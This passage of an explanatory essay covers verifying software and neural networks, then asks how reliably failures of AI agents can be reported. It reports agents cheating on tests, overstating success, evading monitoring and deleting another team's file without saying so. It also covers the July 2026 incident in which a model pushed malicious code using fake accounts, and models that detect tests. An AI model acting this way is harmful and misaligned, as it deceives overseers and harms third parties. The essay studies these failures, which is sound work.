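The counting bug appeared in about 1 of every 20,000 runs of a script written to trigger it. If each run has the same independent chance, someone who runs the script 100 times has a 0.5% chance of seeing the bug, and would need about 60,000 runs for a 95% chance. A maintainer who relied on the script could easily conclude that the report was false, whereas the proof takes no longer to check for a rare failure than for a common one.

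### What the proofs leave open

The tests measured the resources needed to prove a bug more than the ability to find one. For the 57 prepared programs, the researchers told Claude that a bug existed but not where it was. The programs were short, the inserted mistakes were fairly simple, and Claude may have seen the race examples during training. The Saturn search avoids some of these problems, but it covers one library and two bugs.

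The tests also included no false reports. Soundness prevents an agent from proving a bug that is impossible in the model, but the agent might spend a long time trying. If it gives up, the report could be false or the proof could be too difficult. The average costs of $0.43 and $0.71 therefore do not show what it would cost to sort through thousands of reports, many of them false.

Mizzle's proofs depend on Rocq, on a formal model of OCaml, on the tool that translates programs into that model, and on any library specifications that the researchers assume. The model leaves out weak memory, which lets threads on modern computers see each other's writes in different orders. Mizzle assumes that all threads see one common order. This assumption makes it miss some bugs but does not cause false alarms, because real OCaml programs can also behave in every way that the simpler model allows.

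An assumed specification can cause the opposite problem. The researchers assumed that every iteration of a parallel loop could run in its own thread. The library that provides these loops normally groups neighbouring iterations and runs the iterations in each group one after another. In one of the race programs, iterations 0 and 1 write to the same cell. Claude proved that they race, but with the library's default settings both are in the same group and cannot run at the same time, so ThreadSanitizer never reported the race.

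Moine and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that group size is usually a performance setting and that a program should be correct whatever the size. They also proved that another implementation of parallel loops satisfies their specification. A developer who plans to change the setting would want to know about the race, but one who never will could reasonably call the report a false alarm, even though the proof is valid.

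Mizzle cannot yet check most of the reports that security teams receive. It works on OCaml programs, while curl and the Linux kernel are written in C. OCaml programs do not free memory themselves, so Mizzle has no rules for the use of freed memory, the kind of error that caused the serious curl vulnerability in September. CISL and CASL can describe such errors, but not in a language as rich as Mizzle's.

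## What counts as a proven failure of a neural network?

A neural network is a program, but it seldom fails in the ways that Pulse-X or Mizzle can prove. It turns one list of numbers into another by multiplying, adding and applying a few simple functions, using constants called weights that are set by training. An ordinary image classifier runs the same finite sequence of steps for every input, so it never runs forever. It fails by giving a wrong answer, and proving that requires a definition of "wrong".

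Nobody has a formal definition of a misleading answer from a language model, but researchers have formally defined correctness properties for many smaller networks. The most common is local robustness, which means that no small change to a given input alters the network's answer. For an image, "small" usually means that each pixel may change by at most a fixed amount. A single image changed within that limit refutes the property if the network gives it a different label. Anyone can check this by measuring the change and running the network, so the image is a complete witness.

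### A network with two neurons

Many networks use a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0. For example, ReLU(0.6) is 0.6 and ReLU(−0.6) is 0. A unit that applies such a function is called a neuron. This network has two of them, and its input is an image of two pixels, x₁ and x₂, whose brightness runs from 0 to 1:

```
a = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
b = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)
s = a + b
```

The network labels the image "edge" if s is at least 0.5 and "plain" otherwise. The grey image (0.5, 0.5) gives s = 0, so its label is "plain".

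Suppose each pixel may change by up to 0.3. Projected gradient descent, a common search method, starts from a random image within these limits, such as (0.6, 0.5). It repeatedly adjusts the pixels in the direction that raises s while staying within the limits. Here it makes x₁ brighter and x₂ darker until it reaches (0.8, 0.2). Running the network on this image gives a = 0.6, b = 0 and s = 0.6, so the label changes to "edge" and the property fails.

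The witness proves that the network violates the property, but the property may not be sensible. The changed image has a bright half and a dark half, so "edge" is a reasonable label for it. Similarly, some of the infinite loops that Pulse Infinite reported were real but intended.

Now suppose each pixel may change by only 0.2. The difference between the pixels is then at most 0.4, so s never reaches 0.5 and the property holds. An analyser that records only an interval for each value cannot prove this. It finds that x₁ − x₂ lies between −0.4 and 0.4, so a and b each lie between 0 and 0.4, and s between 0 and 0.8. This range includes values above 0.5, so the analyser warns of a failure that cannot happen. The intervals allow a and b to be 0.4 at the same time, but in the network one of them is always 0.

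Splitting the problem into two cases removes the false alarm. If x₁ is at least x₂, then b is 0 and s is at most 0.4. If x₁ is less than x₂, then a is 0 and s is again at most 0.4.

### Why size is the obstacle

The same idea can determine whether any input violates the property for any finite ReLU network over the real numbers, if the property consists of linear inequalities. Once we fix which neurons output 0, the network becomes a linear function, and standard methods can determine whether that case contains a violating input. A network with n neurons has at most 2ⁿ cases, so checking them all always produces an answer. Turing's theorem does not rule this out, because the network has no unbounded loops.

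The difficulty is the number of cases. VNN-COMP, an annual competition for tools that verify neural networks, includes the ACAS Xu networks, which advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 neurons and therefore up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Verifiers avoid checking most of these cases by splitting only where their bounds are too loose to give an answer. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems in less than two minutes each.

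However, no known method is fast on every network. Guy Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that the problem is NP-complete, which means that a fast method for it would also give fast methods for a large family of problems with no known fast method. One of these is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃". *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that turns such lists into ReLU networks. Each input stands for one variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. A neuron that computes ReLU(1 − x₁ − (1 − x₂) − x₃) outputs 1 if the clause above is false and 0 if it is true. Other neurons rule out inputs between 0 and 1. The violating inputs are then exactly the solutions to the original problem.

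Whether a network violates a property is decidable, but the problem's NP-completeness leaves an asymmetry between proving that a violation exists and proving that none does. Running the network once on a violating input confirms the violation, while nobody knows how to give a comparably short proof for every property that holds. NP-completeness does not, however, prove that verification must take exponential time.

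### Violations and proofs in the 2026 competition

The main track of VNN-COMP 2026 had 3,373 problems, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them. The table compares it with three other entrants, including SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool. SuperSimple searches for a counterexample by projected gradient descent and, if it finds none, tries once to prove the property without splitting the problem into cases.

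| Tool | Violations found | Properties proved |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,182 | 1,982 |
| Vibecheck | 1,161 | 1,947 |
| PyRAT | 1,093 | 1,586 |
| SuperSimple | 1,007 | 544 |

SuperSimple found 85% as many violations as the winner but proved only 27% as many properties. This suggests that finding failures requires a much less sophisticated tool than proving their absence, although the winner had a graphics processor and SuperSimple did not.

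Much of the result comes from one benchmark, safeNLP, which supplied 662 of the winner's 1,182 violations. SuperSimple also found all 662. Without safeNLP, SuperSimple's share falls to 66% of the violations and 24% of the proofs, so the gap between the two shares is narrower but remains.

The safeNLP violations also show that a proven failure of a network may not be a failure of the system around it. The benchmark concerns small chatbot classifiers that must recognise, for example, when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. Another model first converts each sentence into 30 numbers. The benchmark's designers reworded each sentence in several ways, converted the versions and drew the smallest box around the resulting points. The classifier must give the right answer everywhere in the box. But a point where it gives the wrong answer may not correspond to any sentence, in which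 case no user could trigger the failure, just as no user could trigger a manifest error in dead code.

The totals don't measure how often neural networks fail, because the designers chose the problems. For the ViT benchmark of image classifiers, they removed images for which a search had already found a violation and images that were easy to prove safe. None of the tools found a violation in the remaining 200 problems.

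A search that finds no violations is weak evidence of safety. Another benchmark, SoundnessBench, contains deliberately planted violations that gradient methods have trouble finding. SuperSimple found none, while α,β-CROWN found 45. SobolBox, another entrant, sometimes reports that a property holds because the outputs it sampled and optimised stay within the permitted range. Its author calls these answers high-confidence but unsound, since an under-approximation of the outputs cannot rule out violations among those it misses.

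Vibecheck came second, and its developers built it in two months using Claude Code, an AI programming tool. Users can check any violation it reports by running the network themselves, so they don't need to trust its code. But when it reports that a property holds, they have to trust the code, because the competition does not yet require a checkable proof. Ladner and colleagues describe such proofs as a longer-term goal.

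### When the arithmetic changes

Most verifiers reason about a network that computes with exact real numbers. Computers round, so the deployed network is a slightly different function. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, give the example of 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴. The exact answer is 1, and 64-bit floating-point arithmetic also gives 1. In 32-bit arithmetic, the addition rounds back to 2²⁴, so the answer is 0.

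Suppose a network's output is this sum. A proof that the output is always at least 1 is correct for the exact network but wrong for the 32-bit version. Conversely, the exact network violates the property "the output is below 0.5", but the violation disappears in 32-bit arithmetic.

The order of operations also matters. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, evaluated from left to right, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0, while 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1. Hardware that adds many numbers in parallel may change the order between runs, so the same network can give different outputs for the same input on the same machine.

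Rounding can also break a property of a network's activation functions. In exact arithmetic, SoftSign, x / (1 + |x|), never decreases as x grows. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) shows that it can decrease in 32-bit arithmetic.

Szász and colleagues proved that a verifier can correctly bound a network's exact output and still fail to bound its output when deployed. They also built networks that behave very differently in a particular computing environment, and every verifier they tested failed to detect the difference. A proof about the exact network therefore offers no protection against an attacker who knows where the network will run. Because these networks were designed to be malicious, the result does not show that ordinary rounding often overturns a proof.

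A bug finder can rule out false reports by running each candidate input on the deployed network. Szász and colleagues note that a search that does this is "complete" for the deployed network, meaning that it never reports a violation of a property that holds there. In O'Hearn's setting, the same guarantee would make it a sound bug finder. If the order of operations varies between runs, one failing run still proves that the network can fail, but a second run may not reproduce the failure, as with the timing bugs in the previous section.

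Earlier editions of VNN-COMP allowed a small tolerance when checking borderline violations, so two contradictory answers could both count as correct. In the two-pixel example, suppose each pixel may change by up to 0.2499. The largest possible s is 0.4998, so the property holds. With a tolerance of 0.0001, however, the image (0.75, 0.25) would count as within the limits. It gives s = 0.5, so one tool could refute the property while another proved it.

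The 2026 rules require the input to obey the original limits exactly. The organisers ignore the tool's reported output and run the network themselves, using a fixed version of the software. If the result violates the property exactly, it counts as a correct violation and overrules any claimed proof. If it violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still gets full points, but the result cannot overrule another tool. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that very close cases can still depend on the software and hardware.

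The check had a large effect on Agate, which gave 955 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Its author attributes part of this to a late bug in the code that wrote out its counterexamples. Agate lost 150 points for each of these answers and gained 10 for each correct one, and it finished last with a score of 0.

### From one failing input to a region

A single violating input doesn't show how many others there are. In *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks*, Zhang, Wang and Kwiatkowska (2023) compute whole regions of inputs that lead to a chosen set of outputs. The set of all such inputs, called the preimage, corresponds to pre(c)q for the network, so an under-approximation of it can serve as the precondition of a backward triple.

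Finding the exact preimage can take time that grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Zhang and colleagues instead replace each neuron with a simpler function that is never larger. For any α between 0 and 1, ReLU(z) is at least αz. In the two-pixel network, choosing α = 1 for a and α = 0 for b gives

s ≥ x₁ − x₂

Every image with x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0.5 therefore gets the label "edge". If the pixels may change by up to 0.3, these images form a small triangle in one corner of the square of allowed images. The opposite choice of α gives a triangle in the opposite corner. Together the triangles cover 1/36 of the square, or about 2.8%, and every image in them violates the property.

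A poor choice of α can make the method miss failures but cannot cause a false alarm. With α = ½ for both neurons, the bound is only s ≥ 0, which identifies no violating images. Zhang and colleagues' algorithm adjusts α to make the region as large as possible, using random samples to estimate its size. It then splits the inputs into parts, as in the proof by cases above, and repeats the process on each part. Stopping the algorithm at any point still gives a valid answer.

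The result puts a lower limit on the share of inputs that fail. Applying the method to the correct outputs as well puts a lower limit on the share that succeed, so the two calculations bound the failure rate from below and above. An over-approximation of the failing inputs could not provide a lower limit on the failure rate because it may include inputs that do not fail.

Images have far more than two pixels, and the original method performed poorly on convolutional networks, a common type of image classifier. *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to these networks. The new version, PREMAP2, ran at least ten times as fast on control tasks. It also completed three times as many of the harder problems about patch attacks, in which part of a traffic sign is covered, for example by a sticker or a patch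 of sunlight.

The share of allowed inputs that fail can differ from the probability of failure in use. If real cameras rarely produce images in a failing region, a region covering 2.8% of the square could contain far fewer than 2.8% of real images. PREMAP2 lets users weight some inputs more heavily, but they have to know which inputs are likely.

### Failures that take many steps

When a network controls a machine, it reads the machine's state at each step and chooses an action that affects the next state. A failure may therefore appear only after many steps, and the analysis has to cover the machine as well as the network. Including the machine can make the problem undecidable again. *ReachNN* (2019) notes that researchers have proved that no algorithm can determine which states most nonlinear systems can reach.

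Goubault and Putot, in *RINO*, compute an outer range, which over-approximates the values the system can reach, and an inner range, which under-approximates them. They use the outer range to prove properties and the inner range to refute them. The method depends on how quickly the outcome changes with the starting state. Suppose the starting value is between −1 and 1, starting at 0 leads to an outcome of 3, and the slope is always between 1 and 2. Moving from 0 to 1 then raises the outcome by between 1 and 2, and moving from 0 to −1 lowers it by between 1 and 2. The system can therefore reach every value from 2 to 4, and no value below 1 or above 5.

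One test of RINO uses a version of Mountain Car, a standard problem in which a car with a weak engine has to climb out of a valley. The car starts at a position between −0.5 and −0.48, and a network controls it for 75 steps. RINO's outer range for the final position runs from −0.871 to −0.683, and its inner range from −0.825 to −0.730. The outer range proves that the car never ends below −0.9, and the inner range refutes the claim that it never ends below −0.8. Neither range settles whether the car can end below −0.85.

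In four of the ten test settings, RINO found no inner range for any variable, so it could not refute anything. This can happen when the slope may be close to 0, because the calculation then cannot guarantee that different starting states lead to different outcomes.

Like a forward triple, RINO's inner range proves that some starting state leads to a failure but doesn't identify that state. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) works backwards, looking for starting states that are all guaranteed to reach a chosen target. One of its methods starts with a box that is too large and shrinks it until an over-approximation of everything reachable from the box lies within the target. If the target is a set of failures, every state in the final box leads to a failure. Another method samples starting states, keeps those that reach the target, and fits a box to them. This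 box must pass the same check, which it may fail if the true set of starting states has a hole in it.

### When the machine is a simulation

Falsification is a simpler approach. A tool runs the controller in a simulator and searches for a run that violates the property. It may measure how close each run comes to a failure and use this to choose the next starting state. The witness is the starting state and any disturbances, such as gusts of wind, and anyone with the same simulator can replay it.

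Such a witness proves that the controller fails in the simulator. Suppose a simulated car travels at 20 metres per second, and its controller brakes 38 metres before an obstacle. If the simulated brakes slow the car by 5 metres per second every second, the car needs 40 metres to stop and hits the obstacle. If the real brakes slow it by 6, the car stops in about 33 metres and the report is a false alarm. If they slow it by only 4, the car needs 50 metres, and the simulator will miss some real collisions.

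RINO's proofs depend on the same kind of assumption because they start from equations for the machine's motion. Some VNN-COMP benchmarks go further and use a second neural network to model the world. In one, a network trained to approximate the motion of a small drone replaces the usual equations. In another, an image generator produces the camera view from a taxiing aircraft, based on the aircraft's position and heading and two numbers that represent the surroundings. The controller may then fail on an image that no real camera would produce.

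Looking for failures that occur across a whole range of values reduces the dependence on exact ones. If the obstacle is only 30 metres away, the car hits it at any braking value from 5 to 6. Goubault and Putot define a robust reachable set, which contains the outcomes that the system can reach for every disturbance within given limits, although the starting state may have to differ from one disturbance to another. A failure in an inner approximation of this set can therefore occur whichever of those disturbances arises, provided that the equations have the right form and the limits are wide enough to include the real machine.

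## Can failures of a language model be reported without false alarms?

A tester can run the language model itself, so the report does not depend on equations or a simulator to predict the model's behaviour. The report can still be wrong in the same three ways as a Pulse-X report. The tested system may differ from the one people use, for instance because the tester switched off a filter. The recorded behaviour may break no rule the developer or user had in mind. The test may also rely on a situation that never arises in use.

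*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test in which an agent had to free space in a shared build cache, a store of files that saves programmers from compiling the same code again. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. A program can confirm that the file is gone, but the deletion is a failure only if agents must not delete files that are in use and this agent could have found out that this file was.

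### Failures that a program can check

An agent is reward hacking when it passes a task's checks but violates the task's purpose. People usually look for reward hacking by reading transcripts or asking another model to judge them, but Efroni (2026) warns in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that both methods can be unreliable. Efroni instead took an existing set of coding tasks and added opportunities to cheat, designed so that a program can detect when an agent uses one.

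Atinafu and Cohen (2026) built detectors of this kind for machine-learning tasks. Each attempt starts in a fresh workspace, which records every change to the code and logs the files the agent opens. The detectors look for changes to the way the score is calculated or reported, and for access to test data that should stay hidden during training. The log does not record why an agent opened a file. An agent that searches a whole folder for one word might open the hidden data without using it, so the designers have to decide whether opening the file is itself a violation.

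*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared automatic checks for cheating with human review, using programming problems on which agents could easily cheat, for example by writing the expected answers into their programs or editing the test files. The researchers looked for edited test files, ran extra tests that the agents had not seen, and asked a language model to judge each attempt. The judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases, and the extra tests improved detection only slightly. Failing an extra test is also weak evidence of cheating, because honest attempts with mistakes fail too.

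### Failures that need a judge

Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 sessions in which people used coding agents for real work. In one session, an agent updating a set of tests deleted a test it had failed to convert, then announced that the conversion was complete. Comparing the files confirms the deletion, but someone has to read the announcement and decide whether it was misleading. Zhang found severe cases of overstated success in around 2% of sessions, and severe cases of evading monitoring in about as many.

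When failures are this rare, even an accurate judge can raise many false alarms. Suppose 2% of the 8,600 sessions, or 172, contain a severe failure, and a judge catches all of them but also wrongly flags 2% of the other 8,428. That adds 169 false alarms, so about half of the judge's reports are wrong. (The judge's error rate here is invented.)

A person can remove most false alarms by reviewing every flagged case. The US standards agency NIST did this when it searched old evaluation records for cheating. It warned that its tool could have missed some cases, and described its figures as detections, not a claim about how any model behaves. If the reviewers were right, NIST's count is an under-approximation.

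*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) found far more cheating than NIST, which it reports had found cheating in 0.3% of its logs from Cybench, a set of security challenges. Kouremetis ran 22 models on 23 tasks with three different prompts and audited all 1,518 transcripts individually. Under the baseline prompt, 37.1% of successful runs involved cheating. The percentages' different denominators explain only part of the gap. The models passed 41.5% of the tasks and solved 26.1% without cheating, so they succeeded by cheating in about 15% of all runs, roughly 50 times NIST's share.

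Kouremetis calls the higher figure the ground truth, but the difference may not all be cheating that NIST missed. NIST examined records collected for other purposes, while Kouremetis ran new tests in which models could look up published solutions on the internet. The difference also depends on how cheating is defined. The other two prompts told the models not to search for solutions, but the baseline prompt did not, so the auditor decided that a search under the baseline prompt was cheating.

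The strictest prompt listed forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure. With this prompt, Kouremetis's measure of the models' tendency to cheat fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed tasks by cheating. These cases are better evidence of a failure because the models broke a written rule.

Asking a model whether it failed is a poor check. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tested five leading models on cyber tasks. According to Constantin (2026), *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked.

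Judges also miss failures, particularly when there is too much for people to read. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes an AI agent's search of roughly 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. The agent found three incidents but overlooked a group of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, also relied on AI agents when it investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face. It had more than a thousand very long transcripts, so it delegated much of the analysis to agents that it called "often-unreliable".

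Collections of complaints provide even weaker evidence. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* gathers 3,607 incidents from public posts and uses a language model to sort them into categories. The site describes them as "Reports, not verified events". METR's catalogue, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, lists 44 incidents and includes only documented cases where an agent clearly acted against its user's intention.

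### The July 2026 attacks

In late July 2026, agents in one of AISI's evaluations attacked real people and organisations. Willison (2026) quotes AISI's technical report, which covers 122 attempts at two cyber challenges between 25 and 28 July. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes one of the challenges, in which an agent had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. To find out what the models could do, AISI gave them access to the open internet and disabled some safety filters.

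AISI's *Incident Report* says that its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving the research systems on 28 July. AISI contained the incident within about an hour and found that agents had taken 19 actions against real targets, across 10 of the 122 runs. eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* attributes 17 of them to Claude Mythos 5 and two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

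AISI (2026) reports that, in the most severe case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic models went on a hacking spree* reports that in some cases the agent chose a harmful method even though it had instructions for solving the challenge as intended.

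The maintainer and the project were real, so nobody can dismiss this report as describing a situation that could never arise. It is less clear how closely the tested system matched the deployed one. AISI said that its test conditions did not reflect commercial use. But iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* points out that Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only to invited members of a defensive security programme, and supplies it without the safety classifiers included in Fable 5, a related model available to the public. The test therefore gives better evidence about the system those members use than about Fable 5.

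What counted as a failure was not fully written down. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that AISI had not told the models to avoid the internet. Anthropic uses "unsanctioned" for actions beyond the intended scope of the evaluation, so it is debatable whether mild cases count, such as looking up a public website. Using fake accounts to push malicious code on a stranger is much harder to defend as an interpretation of the task.

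In August, AISI did not yet know when the agent had realized that its actions were real, or how far it had believed the scenario was fictional, which affects what kind of failure this was. In the four earlier incidents that Anthropic found, the evaluators had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet. Claude did access other people's systems, but this does not show that it would have done so with correct information.

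### Replaying the attack

AISI's researchers recreated the evaluation in simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied how models acted and reasoned in these replays, and separately asked them what the task allowed. As in the original incident, Mythos 5 often reasoned, without valid justification, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though the problems were most prominent in Mythos 5.

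If Mythos 5 attacked only when it believed its targets were simulated, it should have held back when it judged that an attack would harm real people. It did not, which counts against treating the July attack as an honest mistake.

It does not settle the matter, because the replays were simulated. A model that concluded during a replay that its targets were not real was right, even if its justification was invalid. An answer to a direct question also does not show what the model relied on during the task, when nobody had asked.

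Anthropic independently assessed the original transcripts and counted unsanctioned actions in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs. It called the conduct in the fake-accounts case a severe form of dishonesty. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays but more often mentioned that they might be in a test. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the drop in attacks.

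A model that thinks a test scenario isn't real may do things it would not do in use, which produces a false alarm. If it suspects someone is watching, it may instead behave better than usual, which hides a failure. Models can identify some tests. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from MIRI, a research institute concerned with risks from AI, cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which benchmark it was facing, then found and decoded the answers online.

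Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence of a failure even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. The July attack supports this advice, because an evaluator who discarded every run with such reasoning would have discarded an attack on a real maintainer. But a model that fails in a simulation will not always fail in use, and Engadget reports that AISI saw no clear indication that the same activity would occur outside testing.

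A failure in a contrived scenario is like a latent error in Pulse-X. It shows what the system does in that situation, but it counts as a failure of the deployed system only if real use can lead there. In an earlier AISI study, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues had four models work as coding assistants in a simulated AI lab and looked for sabotage of safety research. They confirmed none, though two Claude models frequently refused to take part in some of the work. If they had confirmed sabotage, they would still have had to show that a real lab could give a model the same instructions, tools and opportunities. Zhang's sessions avoid this problem because they came from real work.

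### How often a failure happens

A language model produces text by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and then usually picking one at random. In exact arithmetic, the standard formula gives every token a probability above zero, so almost any text is a possible output, however harmful or absurd, unless the developer cuts off unlikely tokens. An incorrectness triple about an ordinary program is informative because most programs cannot reach most errors. We learn very little from knowing only that a language model can produce some bad output, so a useful report has to give some idea of the output's probability, as the triples of outcome logic can.

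A single transcript of a failure helps a reader estimate the failure rate only if the reader knows how many times the model was run. Suppose a tester runs a model once and it fails. If the true failure rate were below 5%, this would happen less than 5% of the time, so the tester can take 5% as a lower limit with 95% confidence. If the tester instead ran the model 10,000 times and published the only failure, the failure would be just as real, but the lower limit would be about 0.0005%.

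Mythos 5's nine runs out of 43 amount to 21%. If the runs were independent, a standard 95% confidence interval is about 11% to 35%. These figures apply only to those challenges, with the internet on and the safeguards off.

On 1 December 2026, Gray Swan, a company that tests the safety of AI models, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its results. The tracker includes a measure of how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Faisal reports that Gray Swan tests each model in 25 scenarios across 11 environments, with five repeats of every variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the 25 scenarios.

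| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Repeating each variant makes these figures far more informative than single transcripts, but they are still imprecise. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the order of the leading models is uncertain, though the gap between them and the last two is much too large to be due to chance. An average also doesn't show where the cheating happens. A model that cheated in 4% of runs in every scenario would score 4%, but so would a model that always cheated in one of the 25 scenarios and never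 in the others, and that model would be dangerous for anyone whose work resembled that scenario.

The rates also depend on what an agent sees before it starts. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on six leading models, with 20,111 agents that could see a shared record of their teammates' work. When the record was empty and the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 34% of those that saw a cheat rejected by an AI reviewer. The effect carried over to a new problem with an empty record, where 70% of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record.

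A model therefore has no single cheating rate. A measured rate applies only to a particular set of tasks, prompts and surroundings, much as a triple applies to its presumption. MIRI cites a METR report in which Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of one set of tasks. That figure would be a very poor estimate of how often it cheats on ordinary work.

### How close a report can come to a true-positives theorem

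One could prove a true-positives theorem for a simple detector, such as one that raises an alarm only when a log records that the agent deleted a protected file. If the log is accurate, every alarm corresponds to a real deletion, regardless of how the agent's neural network works. Detectors for crashes and edited test files can have the same kind of guarantee. Such an event is a failure only if the agent broke a rule included in the task. It is a failure of a product only if the run also used the product's own settings in a situation that its users can create.

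A report that meets these conditions is about as close to the theorem as a fuzzer's crash report. The report of the July attack meets most of them, as long as the claim is only that Mythos 5, with AISI's settings, tried to get malicious code into a real project. A failure rate given with the number of runs and a description of the tasks can be nearly as reliable, although its guarantee is statistical.

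False alarms are harder to rule out in reports that a model deceived someone or evaded a monitor, because these reports usually depend on a judge's reading of the transcript. The same is true of predictions about ordinary use that are based on contrived scenarios. Unverified complaints carry no guarantee against false alarms, even if many are true.

Witnesses are also harder to share than they are for ordinary programs. The same prompt may give a different output when run again. A tester could record the random choices, but outsiders do not have the weights of most leading models, so they cannot recompute the run. Gray Swan publishes its results for free but keeps its test items private so that developers cannot train on them, which also prevents readers from repeating the tests. According to Faisal, it funds the public tests itself and has written rules on conflicts of interest, but AI developers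 are also among its customers for private testing. Readers therefore have to trust Gray Swan's records, whereas anyone who has the network can check a misclassified image found by Vibecheck by running the network on it.

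## Is finding real failures a better fit than proving their absence?

A tester can show that an AI agent is able to delete another team's files by producing the log of one such deletion. Proving that the agent never will would require defining which files belong to another team, describing every situation the agent might work in, and reasoning about a neural network with billions of weights. Testers can usually demonstrate a failure but not prove its absence, because nobody has a complete definition of how a language model should behave or a complete model of the world it acts in.

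A tester only needs to define failure well enough to recognise one example. Misinformation is very hard to define in general, but a chatbot that cites a nonexistent court case has plainly got something wrong. Testers can also start with a small search, continue for as long as the budget lasts, and keep every failure they have found if they stop early. By O'Hearn's principle of denial, a single real failure refutes any safety claim that rules it out, however many tests the system has passed.

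More searching does not always produce more useful reports. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out that optimising for a bad behaviour can find examples too rare ever to occur in use. It can also miss common ones by searching in the wrong place. A search that finds no failures does not by itself prove that there are none, which is a reason to seek proofs.

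### The argument for guarantees

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues argue that testing alone cannot justify high confidence in a powerful AI system. Users found ways around ChatGPT's safety precautions within a day of its release, despite several months of detailed evaluation. A malicious developer could also plant a backdoor (a hidden trigger for bad behaviour) and use cryptography to make it very hard to find. Even without a backdoor, attackers may be better than testers at finding dangerous inputs.

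They draw a comparison with civil engineering. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade.

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" defines a guaranteed safe system as having three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof or a bound that others can check. For a power grid, the world model might describe how voltages respond to switching, and the specification might require them to stay within limits. The world model should cover every relevant effect, over-approximating where feasible. The verifier should then approve no dangerous actions, though it may reject some safe ones.

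In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) go further and call proof the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence. No system, however intelligent, can prove a false statement or do something that is provably impossible. Checking a proof takes little computation, so people can use a proof without trusting the AI that wrote it. They want powerful hardware to run only programs that come with a proof that they meet their specifications. George Necula proposed such programs in 1998 and called them proof-carrying code.

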